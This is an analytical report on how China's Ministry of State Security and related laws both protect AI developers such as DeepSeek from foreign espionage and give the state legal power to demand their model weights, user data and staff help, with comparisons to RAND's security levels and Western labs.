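# Chinese State Security and AI Developers: Protection, Access and the Comparison with Western Labs

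## The institutions involved and what AI developers need to protect

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian agency for foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and political security. Part of its work is catching foreign spies, who would want the secrets that the country's AI developers hold. Under the National Intelligence Law and other statutes, the ministry can also require firms and citizens to help it. So the agency that guards the secrets of a company such as DeepSeek, a large language model developer in Hangzhou, may also have the legal power to ask for them.

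A Chinese AI developer's security budget is a poor guide to how safe its secrets are, because it doesn't reflect what the state does to keep foreign intelligence services away, or the risk that the state itself may obtain the secrets. Developers in the United States and Europe also get help from their governments and face demands from them, under different rules, so a fair comparison has to count both help and demands on each side.

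### What a developer holds

Security researchers discuss a model's weights more than any other asset. These are the numerical parameters, set during training, that hold the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they combine the results of costly computing, data and research, and because a thief who copies them needs little beyond computing power and the model's architecture to run the model.

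The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which helps defenders a little because their theft is easier to notice than the theft of a page of notes. An intruder may still reach them through a software flaw or a stolen password, an employee may copy them, or a forgotten second copy may sit on a less secure machine. An outsider can also query a public model many times and train an imitation on its answers, a technique known as distillation.

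Protecting weights matters less to much of the Chinese industry than to the leading American labs. DeepSeek and several of its domestic rivals publish the weights of their main models, and as RAND points out, guarding copies of a model that is already public has no value. These firms still have to protect their unreleased models and the know-how behind all their models.

That know-how is harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, studied the unpublished techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A single training method may exist in source code, in an internal document and in the memories of a dozen researchers, and some of the most valuable methods are short enough to pass on in conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model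 performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a developer that made up for limited hardware partly through methods, though they note that the $5.6 million training cost it reported covers only the final run.

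Training code is spread across laptops, shared repositories and engineers' everyday tools. Attackers can reach it through stolen credentials or tampered open-source components, and an internal coding assistant with broad access may show it to unauthorised staff. The 20 experts who advised the study worried most about the staff themselves. Foreign services can bribe or blackmail employees, or place a candidate in a job. Often they do not need to, because people talk too freely at conferences and parties, and engineers who change employers take what they remember with them.

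User data differs from a developer's other secrets because much of the harm from losing it falls on customers. Prompts, uploaded files and account records usually sit on internet-facing servers, where a misconfigured database or a careless administrator can expose them. A government can also order the company to hand them over.

### Attackers and security levels

How much protection these assets need depends on who wants them. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each tier with a security level (SL) that would probably stop attackers in that tier.

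| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of required measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | An insider-threat programme, interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
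| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to US top-secret rules |

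One intelligence service can appear in more than one row. The top cyber-capable states can run over 100 SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of SL5-type operations, so a developer's exposure depends heavily on how highly a foreign government prioritizes it as a target.

RAND built the scale from a list of 38 attack methods and interviews with 32 experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore reflect informed judgement rather than measurement.

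RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" to achieve and that the full set of measures would probably require help from the national security community. A private company has no classified intelligence on who is targeting it, and it cannot run a government background check. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state compromises its models, and that it falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for heavy security. He wants the US government to develop staff screening, share counterintelligence and help to build secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

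Newer work mostly agrees, with some hedging. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes new governing institutions and says companies may eventually need support from their state's intelligence agencies at the highest end of SL4 and SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the top two levels might be impossible without government help. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked experts to rank possible projects, and the experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states as the most important.

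*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most practical of these documents and the least settled. They published it for a task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs, and they want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They add the data going into models, which an attacker could poison, to the list of things to defend. They consider their scheme for vetting staff the closest the private sector can get to government clearance, but they leave open whether it is strong enough.

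The agreement among these publications is less independent than their number suggests. Nevo was the lead author of the RAND report and a co-author of the studies by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues and Gekker and colleagues, and the other two works borrow the same five levels. Gekker and colleagues also disclose that several of them work for a firm that sells the type of security services they recommend. The case for government help still looks sound where it rests on powers a company plainly lacks. How much help developers need, and at which level they begin to need it, is much less certain.

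Nearly all this work is written with American companies in mind, and some of the measures hardest for them to adopt may be easier to impose in China. The top two levels for protecting methods include strict rules on foreign travel and vetting to a government standard, which a private American employer would struggle to enforce. Chinese authorities can order some of these measures directly, and have reportedly restricted travel by AI staff.

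Most of the RAND report's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government trying to steal weights in secret. RAND warns that where intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil, developers will find their weights significantly harder to secure than the analysis implies. RAND names no country in that passage, but the point also applies to China. A developer there could reach SL4 against American intelligence and still have no defence against a lawful order from the MSS, because the levels describe resistance to intruders and the MSS can serve an order without breaking in.

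### The Ministry of State Security

China's leaders created the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 1983 by merging the counterintelligence department of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with the Chinese Communist Party's Central Investigation Department. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) explains that one motive was fear of foreign infiltration as the country opened its economy. The MSS staffed its provincial bureaus largely with former police personnel, while military bodies dominated intelligence work abroad. It began as a largely domestic service, and counterintelligence at home has remained central to its work. Protecting a Chinese AI lab from foreign spies falls within that original role. Foreign readers tend to know the MSS for hacking, and US authorities have repeatedly tied it to intrusions into American targets.

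In Chinese statutes, "state security organs" means the Ministry of State Security and its provincial and local bureaus. For decades, each bureau answered both to the ministry hierarchy above it and to the local party committee for political and legal affairs, which controlled staff numbers and most of the budget. A reform in 2000 only partly centralised the system. In 2016-17 the leadership placed the bureaus under "vertical leadership", which appears to have moved the power to appoint and oversee local officials from the local party committee to the next level up within the ministry. Edward Schwarck, an analyst whom Greitens cites, considers this the most important change in China's civilian intelligence system since 1983. A provincial government with a prized local AI developer probably now has less room to soften what the state security bureau asks of that developer. This is an inference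 from the structure, and the effect may be weaker in practice.

The ministry has had trouble keeping its own secrets. Xi Jinping came to power shortly after the authorities reportedly broke up a significant network of American informants in China, some of whom worked inside the MSS. The ministry was also rumoured to have been close to Zhou Yongkang, the internal security chief whom Xi later purged. Xi responded with purges and discipline campaigns. The security of any developer's material that ends up with the ministry depends on whether those measures worked.

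Chen Yixin was minister of state security when Greitens' article was published in February 2025. He has a physics degree and was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province between 2002 and 2007. In July 2020, as a senior official of the party commission that oversees the police, courts and security services, he announced a "rectification" campaign across all of them, which he helped to run. He became minister after mid-2022, and under him the ministry has taken on a much more public role, including opening a social media account in July 2023.

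The size of the Ministry of State Security is unknown. The historian Calder Walton gives an estimate of 800,000 employees, compared with about 480,000 for the Soviet KGB at its height, and attributes it to an anonymous FBI official. A single unnamed source in a rival service is too weak a basis for any calculation.

### Other Chinese agencies

Several other bodies deal with AI developers, though news reports may refer to any of them simply as "Beijing" or "the authorities". The Ministry of Public Security kept responsibility for ordinary policing after 1983. It investigates cybercrime and supervises the graded network-security rules that Chinese companies must follow. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews generative AI services offered to the public and assesses transfers of important data abroad. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes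 industrial policy for software and telecommunications and regulates data security in those industries. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, including those on technology.

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection manages classified information, which Chinese law divides into three grades. It is also an office of the Communist Party's Central Committee, under a second name. Officials can classify matters in science and technology as state secrets, so a developer that does sensitive work for the government may also have to follow this agency's rules.

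These distinctions affect what a piece of evidence can show. If the Ministry of Commerce refuses an export licence for an AI technology, the refusal keeps the technology in China, but it is not evidence that the MSS was involved or that anyone in government has seen the code.

### Protection, claim and the evidence for each

State-supplied protection is the counterintelligence, warnings, vetting, travel control and prosecution that a government provides and pays for. Lab-funded security is the staff, tools and controls that the developer pays for. A state claim is a government's legal or practical power to obtain the developer's data, technology, staff time or cooperation.

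The same act can protect a lab and strengthen the state's claim on it. An officer who inspects a lab's network for foreign intrusion also learns how the network is laid out. If he takes copies away, the lab depends on his agency to keep them safe. If a foreign service then steals them from the agency, that is a custody leak, the loss of a developer's secrets from a state body or contractor that holds them. The informants inside the MSS are the reason to take that possibility seriously.

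Officials can have a legal power over a firm without using it. Statutes set out what officials may demand and what penalties a firm risks by refusing, but not how often officials make such demands or which firms receive them. Most of the disagreement about Chinese AI firms is over how much evidence of these powers, or of their use, can prove.

Statements by the MSS are good evidence of what the ministry wants people to believe and fear, but weaker evidence of what it has done, especially when a case story omits the company's name and the date. Greitens records that in late 2023 the ministry described its social media account as a platform for promoting Xi's thinking on law and security and for educating the public, which is a reason to expect it to choose cases that teach a lesson.

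Journalists can give more detail about a measure against a particular company, often well before any official confirms it. They usually rely on anonymous sources, who may not know which agency gave the instruction or whether it was a formal order or strong advice.

The best evidence of use is a record of access, such as a court file, a leaked contract or a company's own disclosure that it handed something over. Such a record can establish that a given official obtained given data, but not how common the practice is. These records are scarce, and their scarcity is hard to interpret because an intelligence service and a company that has complied with it both have good reasons to say nothing.

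## Laws that oblige developers to assist the state

Three Chinese statutes give state security organs legal grounds to ask an AI developer for help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 creates a general duty to support intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers requests for data, and the Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025, covers technical support. The National Intelligence Law has drawn the most attention abroad, largely because of a single sentence. The other two matter at least as much to an AI developer because they more closely describe what an officer would ask for.

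### The National Intelligence Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the National Intelligence Law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre (Carlsson, 2025), calls it the first public regulation of Chinese intelligence work.

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about that work. In return, the state promises to protect those who help. The legislature revised the law in April 2018 but kept this duty.

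A lot depends on what "in accordance with the law" limits, and the English translations, which put the phrase in different places, can't settle this. In *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, organisations must provide support "according to the law", which suggests that a company could ask which law requires the help and on what terms. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) puts the phrase at the end of the sentence, where it may describe the intelligence work instead. On that reading, a company would have to help with anything the agency is lawfully doing.

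Article 14 gives the agencies a matching power to require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation" from organisations and citizens when the agencies are lawfully doing intelligence work. The article doesn't define "necessary" or call for a written order or a time limit. It also doesn't require approval for these requests, although Article 15 requires strict approval procedures before agencies use technical surveillance.

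Under Article 5, state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence can all use these powers. The military agencies belong to a separate hierarchy. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, only the Central Military Commission, China's top military command, decides whom they report to. A request from military intelligence could therefore reach a developer without the MSS being involved.

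Article 16 lets officers with the proper papers, subject to state rules, enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or obtain files, materials and objects. Tanner points out that, among individuals, Article 7 binds only citizens, while Article 16 lets officers question anyone, including a foreign researcher at a Chinese lab. Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment if they need to. They must return what they used, pay for it and compensate the owner for losses. The list doesn't mention computing power. An agency could argue that a data centre is a building full of communications equipment, but the article's drafters seem to have had cars, telephones and offices in mind.

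The law also restrains the agencies, at least on paper. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or to disclose trade secrets and personal information, and officers who do so can be punished under Article 31. Article 27 allows anyone to report abuses. The authority that receives the report must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate.

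Tanner notes, though, that companies may have to complain to the agencies they are complaining about, and that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a complaint is pending. A developer that had already handed over its weights would gain little from winning its complaint months later.

Under Article 28, an agency can recommend that an employer discipline someone who obstructs intelligence work. State security organs or the police can warn the person or detain them for up to 15 days, and they can be prosecuted if their conduct amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work, so an engineer who told a journalist about a request would take a considerable risk. The law does not set a fine for companies.

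### Requests for data and technical support

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 35 lets the police and state security organs obtain data they need to safeguard national security or investigate crimes, and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), produced by a Stanford University project, the authorities must "undergo strict approval procedures according to relevant State provisions". China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), on the state-owned newspaper's website, uses "strict approval formalities", which sounds slightly more routine. Under either wording, the statute leaves other rules to determine who approves a request and on what grounds. Article 35 does not require a court's consent or oblige the officer to show the company the approval.

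Article 48 sets the penalty for refusing. The authorities order the company to comply, warn it and fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,400 to $73,500 at the April 2026 exchange rate). They also fine the managers and other staff directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each (about $1,500 to $14,700).

Article 48 punishes a company much more harshly for giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without Chinese approval than for refusing a request from Chinese officers. If giving the data abroad has serious consequences, the company risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its business licence. The article does not threaten a company's licence for refusing Chinese officers.

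The Data Security Law also imposes duties on officials. Article 38 requires state bodies to collect data only within their legal responsibilities and to keep any personal information and commercial secrets they obtain confidential. Article 50 penalizes officials with data-security duties who abuse their authority, and Article 12 allows anyone to complain about a violation.

China's Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and an amended version came into force on 1 January 2026 with higher fines, a longer reach abroad and a new article supporting AI development, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to the police and state security organs when they are acting lawfully to safeguard national security or investigate crimes, according to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law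 of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Older commentary calls this Article 28. The number changed when the legislature inserted two new articles ahead of it, as shown by the text of the amending decision in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

The amendments did not change the obligations of network operators, including this duty, according to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a summary by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm takes "network operators" to mean businesses that use any public or private network, which would include every AI developer. The 2016 version of the law also provided for fines on operators that refused to give this support.

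Article 30 contains no approval procedure. Other articles give users and companies some protection. Article 42 requires operators to keep user information secret, and Article 44 bars them from giving personal information to others without consent. Officials who supervise cybersecurity must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential under Article 47. Article 32 also bars officials from using what they learn through cybersecurity protection work for any other purpose. It may not bind an officer who wants help with an espionage case, because that is a different job.

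Some of the law's routine duties make it easier for operators to fulfil a later request from the state. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months, and services such as instant messaging and online publishing must collect their users' real identities. If the identity rule covers a chatbot, an officer who obtains a conversation may also learn who the user was.

Developers must also give the state some information without being asked. Article 24 requires providers to report security flaws in their products to the authorities. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, NCSC (2023), describes a separate 2021 rule that bars companies from publishing such flaws or sharing them overseas until the authorities have assessed them. The NCSC warns that this delay may let the authorities exploit the flaws first. The rule would apply to AI developers' products as it does to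 other software.

### The dispute over the National Intelligence Law

Tanner, an analyst of Chinese policing and internal security, reads the National Intelligence Law of 2017 as a shift from defence to offence, because it obliges companies to help with intelligence work in general. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had obliged them to prevent and stop espionage, though it already let officers enter premises, inspect records and requisition equipment. Article 2 of the 2017 law ties intelligence work to state power, territorial integrity, economic and social development and other national interests, and Tanner concludes that virtually any issue could fall within it.

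He is right about the wording, but the law probably changed a company's position less than he implies. The National Security Law of 2015 already required citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security organs, the police and the military, according to China Justice Observer, a legal information website. Carlsson argues that the intelligence law confirmed an existing practice and made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. On this view, the main change in 2017 was that the government openly claimed a power to require help with intelligence work.

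*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, takes the offensive reading much further by treating Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal foreign secrets. Article 7 doesn't mention theft or foreign targets, so this claim is a prediction about how the agencies would use the duty to assist. Only evidence of their conduct could support it.

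Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued the opposite in the *Financial Times*, writing that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. Article 11 partly supports him. It directs the agencies to collect information about foreign-backed conduct that harms China's security or interests, so that the authorities can prevent, stop or punish it. But Article 11 doesn't confine the agencies to that task. Under Article 2 they also inform major national decisions, which can draw on intelligence unrelated to catching spies. Article 10 allows them to use the necessary means at home and abroad.

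Even if Gu is right, AI developers gain less from his reading than one might expect, because a defensive investigation can require the same material as an offensive operation. For example, an officer looking for a foreign agent among a chatbot's users will want their conversations, and one who suspects that a foreign service has copied a lab's model may want the model for comparison.

Jeremy Daum, editor of the website China Law Translate, is sceptical of the alarm for more technical reasons. In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), he finds it far from clear that the drafters of Article 7 wanted people to actively gather or share information. The law does not define "intelligence", and he considers Article 11 the best indication of what the term covers. He adds that the phrase "in accordance with law" might bring in limits from other statutes, such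 as the Personal Information Protection Law. He also finds no mechanism for enforcing Article 7, since the penalties apply only to people who obstruct intelligence work.

Whether Daum is right about enforcement depends on what "obstruct" means in Article 28. Tanner objects that the law doesn't distinguish obstruction from a failure to help, so an officer could treat a polite refusal as an offence. The 2021 Data Security Law is weak evidence for Daum's view, because in it the same legislature expressly penalised refusal to cooperate, which it had not done in the 2017 law. But the two laws are four years apart, and an officer may not care about the difference. Most managers would also fear fifteen days in detention more than a fine.

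Commentators disagree about how the law applies to companies, too. A draft from May 2017 listed enterprises among those who had to help, while the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner sees this as a concession, although he doubts its practical value because officers could still approach a company's staff as individuals. Mannheimer Swartling and Carlsson think the drafters chose "organisations" to cover every kind of body. Their reading is more convincing because Article 1 of the Cybersecurity Law refers to "citizens, legal persons, and other organizations". A company is a legal person, so the word "other" implies that companies are a type of organisation.

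The law firm Mannheimer Swartling concludes that the law could apply to all of a Chinese group's subsidiaries, including those abroad, and to Chinese citizens wherever they live, because it contains no explicit geographical limit. The firm adds that an agency could more simply ask the parent company in China to instruct its subsidiary, or to replace the subsidiary's managers with Chinese citizens.

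Mannheimer Swartling based this analysis on an English translation of the law and principles of public international law. It said it was not interpreting the law under China's domestic legal system, and it did not examine what the law requires companies to do. Its report is good evidence that a Chinese authority could claim jurisdiction over a foreign subsidiary, but poor evidence that Chinese officials or judges would read the law that way.

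In May 2018, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, submitted a contrary opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which stated that the law's territorial jurisdiction does not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Zhong Lun is better placed than Mannheimer Swartling to interpret Chinese law, but its client had a commercial interest in the answer. Even if the opinion is correct, it doesn't protect the parent company. If a foreign user's conversations are stored on a server in China, the legal position of a subsidiary in another country is irrelevant.

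### What the Data Security Law changed

Daum's observation that Article 7 lacks a sanction is still fair, but since September 2021 a developer that refuses a request for data can be penalized under Article 48 of the Data Security Law.

A developer that spends millions of dollars on a single training run could easily pay the maximum fine. The personal fines on managers may be a stronger deterrent. Article 48 doesn't make clear whether the authorities can fine a company again if it keeps refusing, which would matter a great deal to a developer prepared to pay rather than hand over its model weights.

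The Data Security Law can also be read, more reassuringly, as a limit on the older National Intelligence Law, since lawyers commonly prefer a later, more specific rule to an earlier, general one. On this reading, a state security bureau that wants data must obtain strict approval under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, even though Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law doesn't mention approval. This would also give some meaning to the words "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law.

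The argument is reasonable but leaves gaps. Article 35 names the police and state security organs but not military intelligence, so a military agency might still rely on the National Intelligence Law alone. Article 35 also doesn't cover help that involves no data. The approval it requires may come from a superior in the same bureau, which would stop an officer acting alone but not a bureau that exceeds its authority.

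A company may also be unable to check whether the officer followed the procedure. Tanner warned in 2017 that officials might keep the National Intelligence Law's implementing rules secret or restrict them to internal circulation. If they treat the approval rules for data the same way, a developer has to trust the officer's claim to have followed them.

### Three requests to one developer

Suppose a provincial state security bureau contacts a developer that runs a public chatbot and is training an unreleased model. The bureau asks for one user's chat logs, a copy of the new model's weights, and the help of two engineers.

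| Request | Main articles | Approval required by those articles | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's chat logs | Data Security Law, Article 35; National Intelligence Law, Articles 14 and 16 | Strict approval under Article 35 | Fines on the company and responsible staff |
| Model weights | The same, if weights are "data" | The same, if weights are "data" | The same, if weights are "data" |
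| Engineers' help | Cybersecurity Law, Article 30; National Intelligence Law, Article 14 | None | Probably a fine, as under the 2016 version of the Cybersecurity Law |

In all three cases, officers might also treat a refusal as obstruction under the National Intelligence Law and detain the person who refused.

The request for the chat logs is the most straightforward because they are plainly data. The bureau can use Article 35 to obtain them if it needs them for national security or a criminal investigation. The article does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign users. The bureau would have to complete its approval procedure, and Article 38 would require it to keep the user's information confidential.

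Article 35 doesn't require officers to name a user, so it's unclear whether they could request every conversation on a given subject. It also doesn't address whether the developer may tell the user about a request. If the request is part of intelligence work, the secrecy duty in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law probably prevents this.

A request for model weights depends on whether they count as data, which they probably do. Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", and a weights file is an electronic record. Article 38 supports this reading because it includes commercial secrets among the data that state bodies may come to hold, and the weights of an unreleased model are a valuable commercial secret. This conclusion rests on the wording of the law, and a regulator or court could take a narrower view.

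If model weights did not count as data, the bureau could still use Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law, which lets officers obtain relevant materials and objects. The approval procedure in Article 35 of the Data Security Law and the fine in Article 48 would then not apply.

Under Article 35, the bureau must also need the weights for national security or a criminal investigation, which would seem to rule out taking a model just because it would be useful. But Chinese law defines national security broadly, and the article doesn't entitle the developer to be told the reason or to dispute it.

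Model weights also differ from the property, such as cars, that Article 17 of the National Intelligence Law tells officers to return. Once an agency has copied the weights, the developer cannot confirm that the agency has deleted every copy, and any copy it keeps could leak from its custody.

The engineers are the hardest case because Article 35 doesn't cover labour. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law fits best if the bureau wants technical support for a lawful investigation, such as help searching the chat logs or understanding how the model stores them. It fits less well if the bureau wants the engineers to adapt the model for its own use. Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law might cover that as "necessary" assistance, but the law sets no test of necessity or limit on how long the work may last.

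It is also unclear whether the developer would be paid. Article 25 provides for compensation for property losses that result from helping, but two months of an engineer's time might not qualify. The bureau has a more ordinary option under Article 12, which lets agencies set up cooperative relationships with organisations and entrust work to them. Such a contract may suit both sides better than a demand, but an outsider would find it hard to tell how freely the developer had agreed.

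The bureau could also bypass the company and approach its engineers directly. Engineers who are Chinese citizens have their own duty to assist under Article 7, and Tanner expected officers to approach corporate staff this way. An engineer who agreed to help might then have to keep it secret from his employer. To the developer's security team, he would look much like the insider that RAND's SL3 measures are supposed to catch.

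### Whether a developer could refuse

A developer would have few formal ways to resist any of these requests. Tanner found nothing in the National Intelligence Law that explicitly lets people decline to answer questions or withhold support. He also doubted that a company's Chinese lawyers could push back very far, because 2016 regulations punish lawyers for statements or actions that the authorities consider a threat to national security. American companies, by comparison, have challenged intelligence demands in federal court. A corporate security specialist on a 2017 teleconference feared that officers could simply arrive at a company's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation.

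Carlsson argues that individuals and companies find it hard to oppose the authorities because the legal system is part of the party-state. She attributes this to power relations and custom rather than to the wording of any statute. Daum, despite his doubts about Article 7, also accepts that a direct request from the police or a security agency would be hard to resist in any meaningful way. Their shared conclusion is more credible because they hold quite different views of the law, but neither supports it with a count of companies that tried to refuse.

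The small fines fit this view. Losing officials' goodwill would hurt a developer much more than a fine under Article 48. The developer needs regulators to clear its chatbot for public use, and it may want government contracts or permission to export its technology. A manager would think of this even if no official mentioned it.

The statutes may still affect how officials make a request. An approval requirement creates a record inside the bureau, and an officer who skips it gives his rivals and superiors something to use against him, which is a risk in a ministry that has been purged repeatedly. A developer could ask to see the officer's papers, offer one user's logs when the bureau wanted a thousand users' logs, or propose running the model for the bureau on the company's own machines so that the weights stay there. Such bargaining is probably more realistic than outright refusal, and a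 company that senior leaders value would have the best chance of success.

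## Laws that protect developers from foreign spying

The state security organs that can ask a developer for its weights are also responsible for protecting them from foreign spies. How Chinese law protects a company's secrets depends largely on whether they fit a legal category, such as state secrets or "core data". Each category has its own duties and inspectors.

### The wider definition of espionage

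China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the new version took effect on 1 July. Article 4 of the official English text, published by China Daily as *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), defines espionage to include any activity that endangers national security if an espionage organisation or its agent carries it out, instigates it or pays for it. An American intelligence service's theft of a Chinese lab's unreleased weights would fit this definition if the authorities considered it a danger to national security, even if the weights weren't officially marked secret.

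Foreigners with no link to an intelligence service can also commit espionage if they steal, illegally buy or illegally provide secret material, or unclassified files and objects "related to national security or interests". The law firm Pillsbury explains that the 2023 revision gave this unclassified material the same protections as state secrets. So if a foreign competitor bribed an engineer for a lab's training code, state security officers could open an espionage case, where previously the lab might have had only a commercial dispute.

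The law doesn't define "national security or interests", so nobody can check in advance whether the term covers a particular training method. This vagueness helps developers who want the state's protection without going through a classification procedure, but it puts engineers at risk, because one who describes the method to a foreign recruiter may learn only afterwards that he may have helped a spy.

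The clause on cyberattacks is narrower, covering espionage organisations and their accomplices when they hack, disrupt or take control of the networks of a state organ, a "secret-related entity" or key information infrastructure. An ordinary chatbot company may not qualify as any of these. Stealing model weights over the network could still count as espionage under the broader clauses, so the gap matters more for sabotage. If a foreign intelligence service wiped a lab's training cluster without stealing anything, prosecutors would have to argue that the attack endangered national security.

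Article 36 requires a state security organ that discovers a risk of cyberattack to promptly notify the responsible departments, which can order internet service providers to fix flaws, suspend services or close websites. In an emergency, the state security organ can order some of these steps itself. A developer might therefore learn of a foreign intrusion that its own staff had missed and, at the same time, receive an order to take its chatbot offline.

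### Duties on every organisation and powers to inspect

Every enterprise in China must guard against espionage, whether or not it holds anything secret. Article 12 makes companies responsible for their own precautions and for educating their staff, and Article 16 requires them to report any espionage they discover.

The China Daily text lists mild penalties for neglecting precautions. State security officers can order the company to improve and then call in its managers for a talk. If harm results, they can issue a warning or a notice of criticism, and in serious cases other authorities discipline the people responsible. The article does not provide for fines. However, a company that refuses officers access to data faces fines under the Data Security Law. That law also provides for fines of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) when poor data security leads to a large leak.

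Article 25 lets officers on a counter-espionage assignment examine an organisation's electronic equipment, facilities, programs and tools. They need the approval of the head of a state security organ at the level of a large city or above, so the bureau in Hangzhou could probably authorise an inspection of DeepSeek without asking Beijing. If the officers find a danger to national security, they order the company to remove it immediately. If the company refuses or the danger remains, they can seal or seize the equipment.

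Article 26 lets officers obtain documents and data with the same level of approval, within the limits of their assignment. At least two officers must take part, and they must show their papers. Companies have somewhat better formal remedies under this law than under the National Intelligence Law. They can ask for an administrative review of a penalty or compulsory measure within 60 days and then sue. A developer could use this route if officers seized its servers, but it is less clear that it could challenge the copying of a file.

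Under Article 33, the ministry can also impose an exit ban on a Chinese citizen who might harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests after leaving the country. The article doesn't require suspicion of a crime.

### How the key-unit system works

The ministry had already issued more detailed rules, which took effect on 26 April 2021. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (2021) translates them into English. The rules give all organisations basic counter-espionage duties, and give heavier duties to "key units", which state security organs select and guide. The 2023 law wrote this system into statute.

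State security organs draw up the list of key units together with the departments that supervise each industry. They consider an organisation's type, industry, foreign ties, past security incidents and how much secret material it handles. They then notify each unit in writing. CGTN (2021), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that the ministry was still preparing the list and would adjust it regularly. The provisions do not describe any way for a company to apply for a place on the list or to contest being listed.

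No AI developer is publicly known to be a key unit, but the list is confidential, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Definition of "Espionage Activities"*, so some could be on it. When the rules came out, Mai reported in *China opens new front in national fight against spy threats* that the ministry was expected to list government bodies, defence contractors and social groups. A leading AI lab with foreign customers and government contracts would fit several of the criteria today, but it is not publicly known whether any lab has received the letter.

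A lab that did receive it would take on the following duties. The right-hand column gives the leak that each duty might prevent at an AI developer.

| Area | What the key unit must do | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Vet people for posts with access to secrets before they start, and have them sign a security commitment | A foreign service places a candidate in the lab |
| Training and reporting | Regularly train staff who handle secrets or deal with foreigners, and have them report national security matters | A foreign contact slowly recruits an engineer |
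| Travel | Brief staff before trips, supervise them abroad and interview them on return | A researcher says too much at a conference |
| Foreign cooperation | Prepare security measures and emergency plans | A research partner copies shared code |
| Technology | Install equipment that meets counter-espionage standards | An intruder reaches the weights through the network |
| Self-inspection | Check its own precautions regularly and fix what it finds | A forgotten copy of a model sits on a weak server |

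The vetting rule applies to "classified personnel", so it may not cover anyone at a private lab that holds no state secrets. Such a lab could still vet its model engineers, but the provisions don't clearly require it to. Operators of critical information infrastructure, by contrast, must vet their security managers and the staff in critical positions.

In return, state security organs can give key units manuals, written advice, training and warnings, and they can give other organisations the same help. They must also regularly analyse the espionage threat and inform the units concerned. A specific warning, for example that a foreign service is targeting a certain team, would be much more useful to a lab than a manual. The provisions don't require warnings to be that specific, and an agency protecting its sources would often withhold the details.

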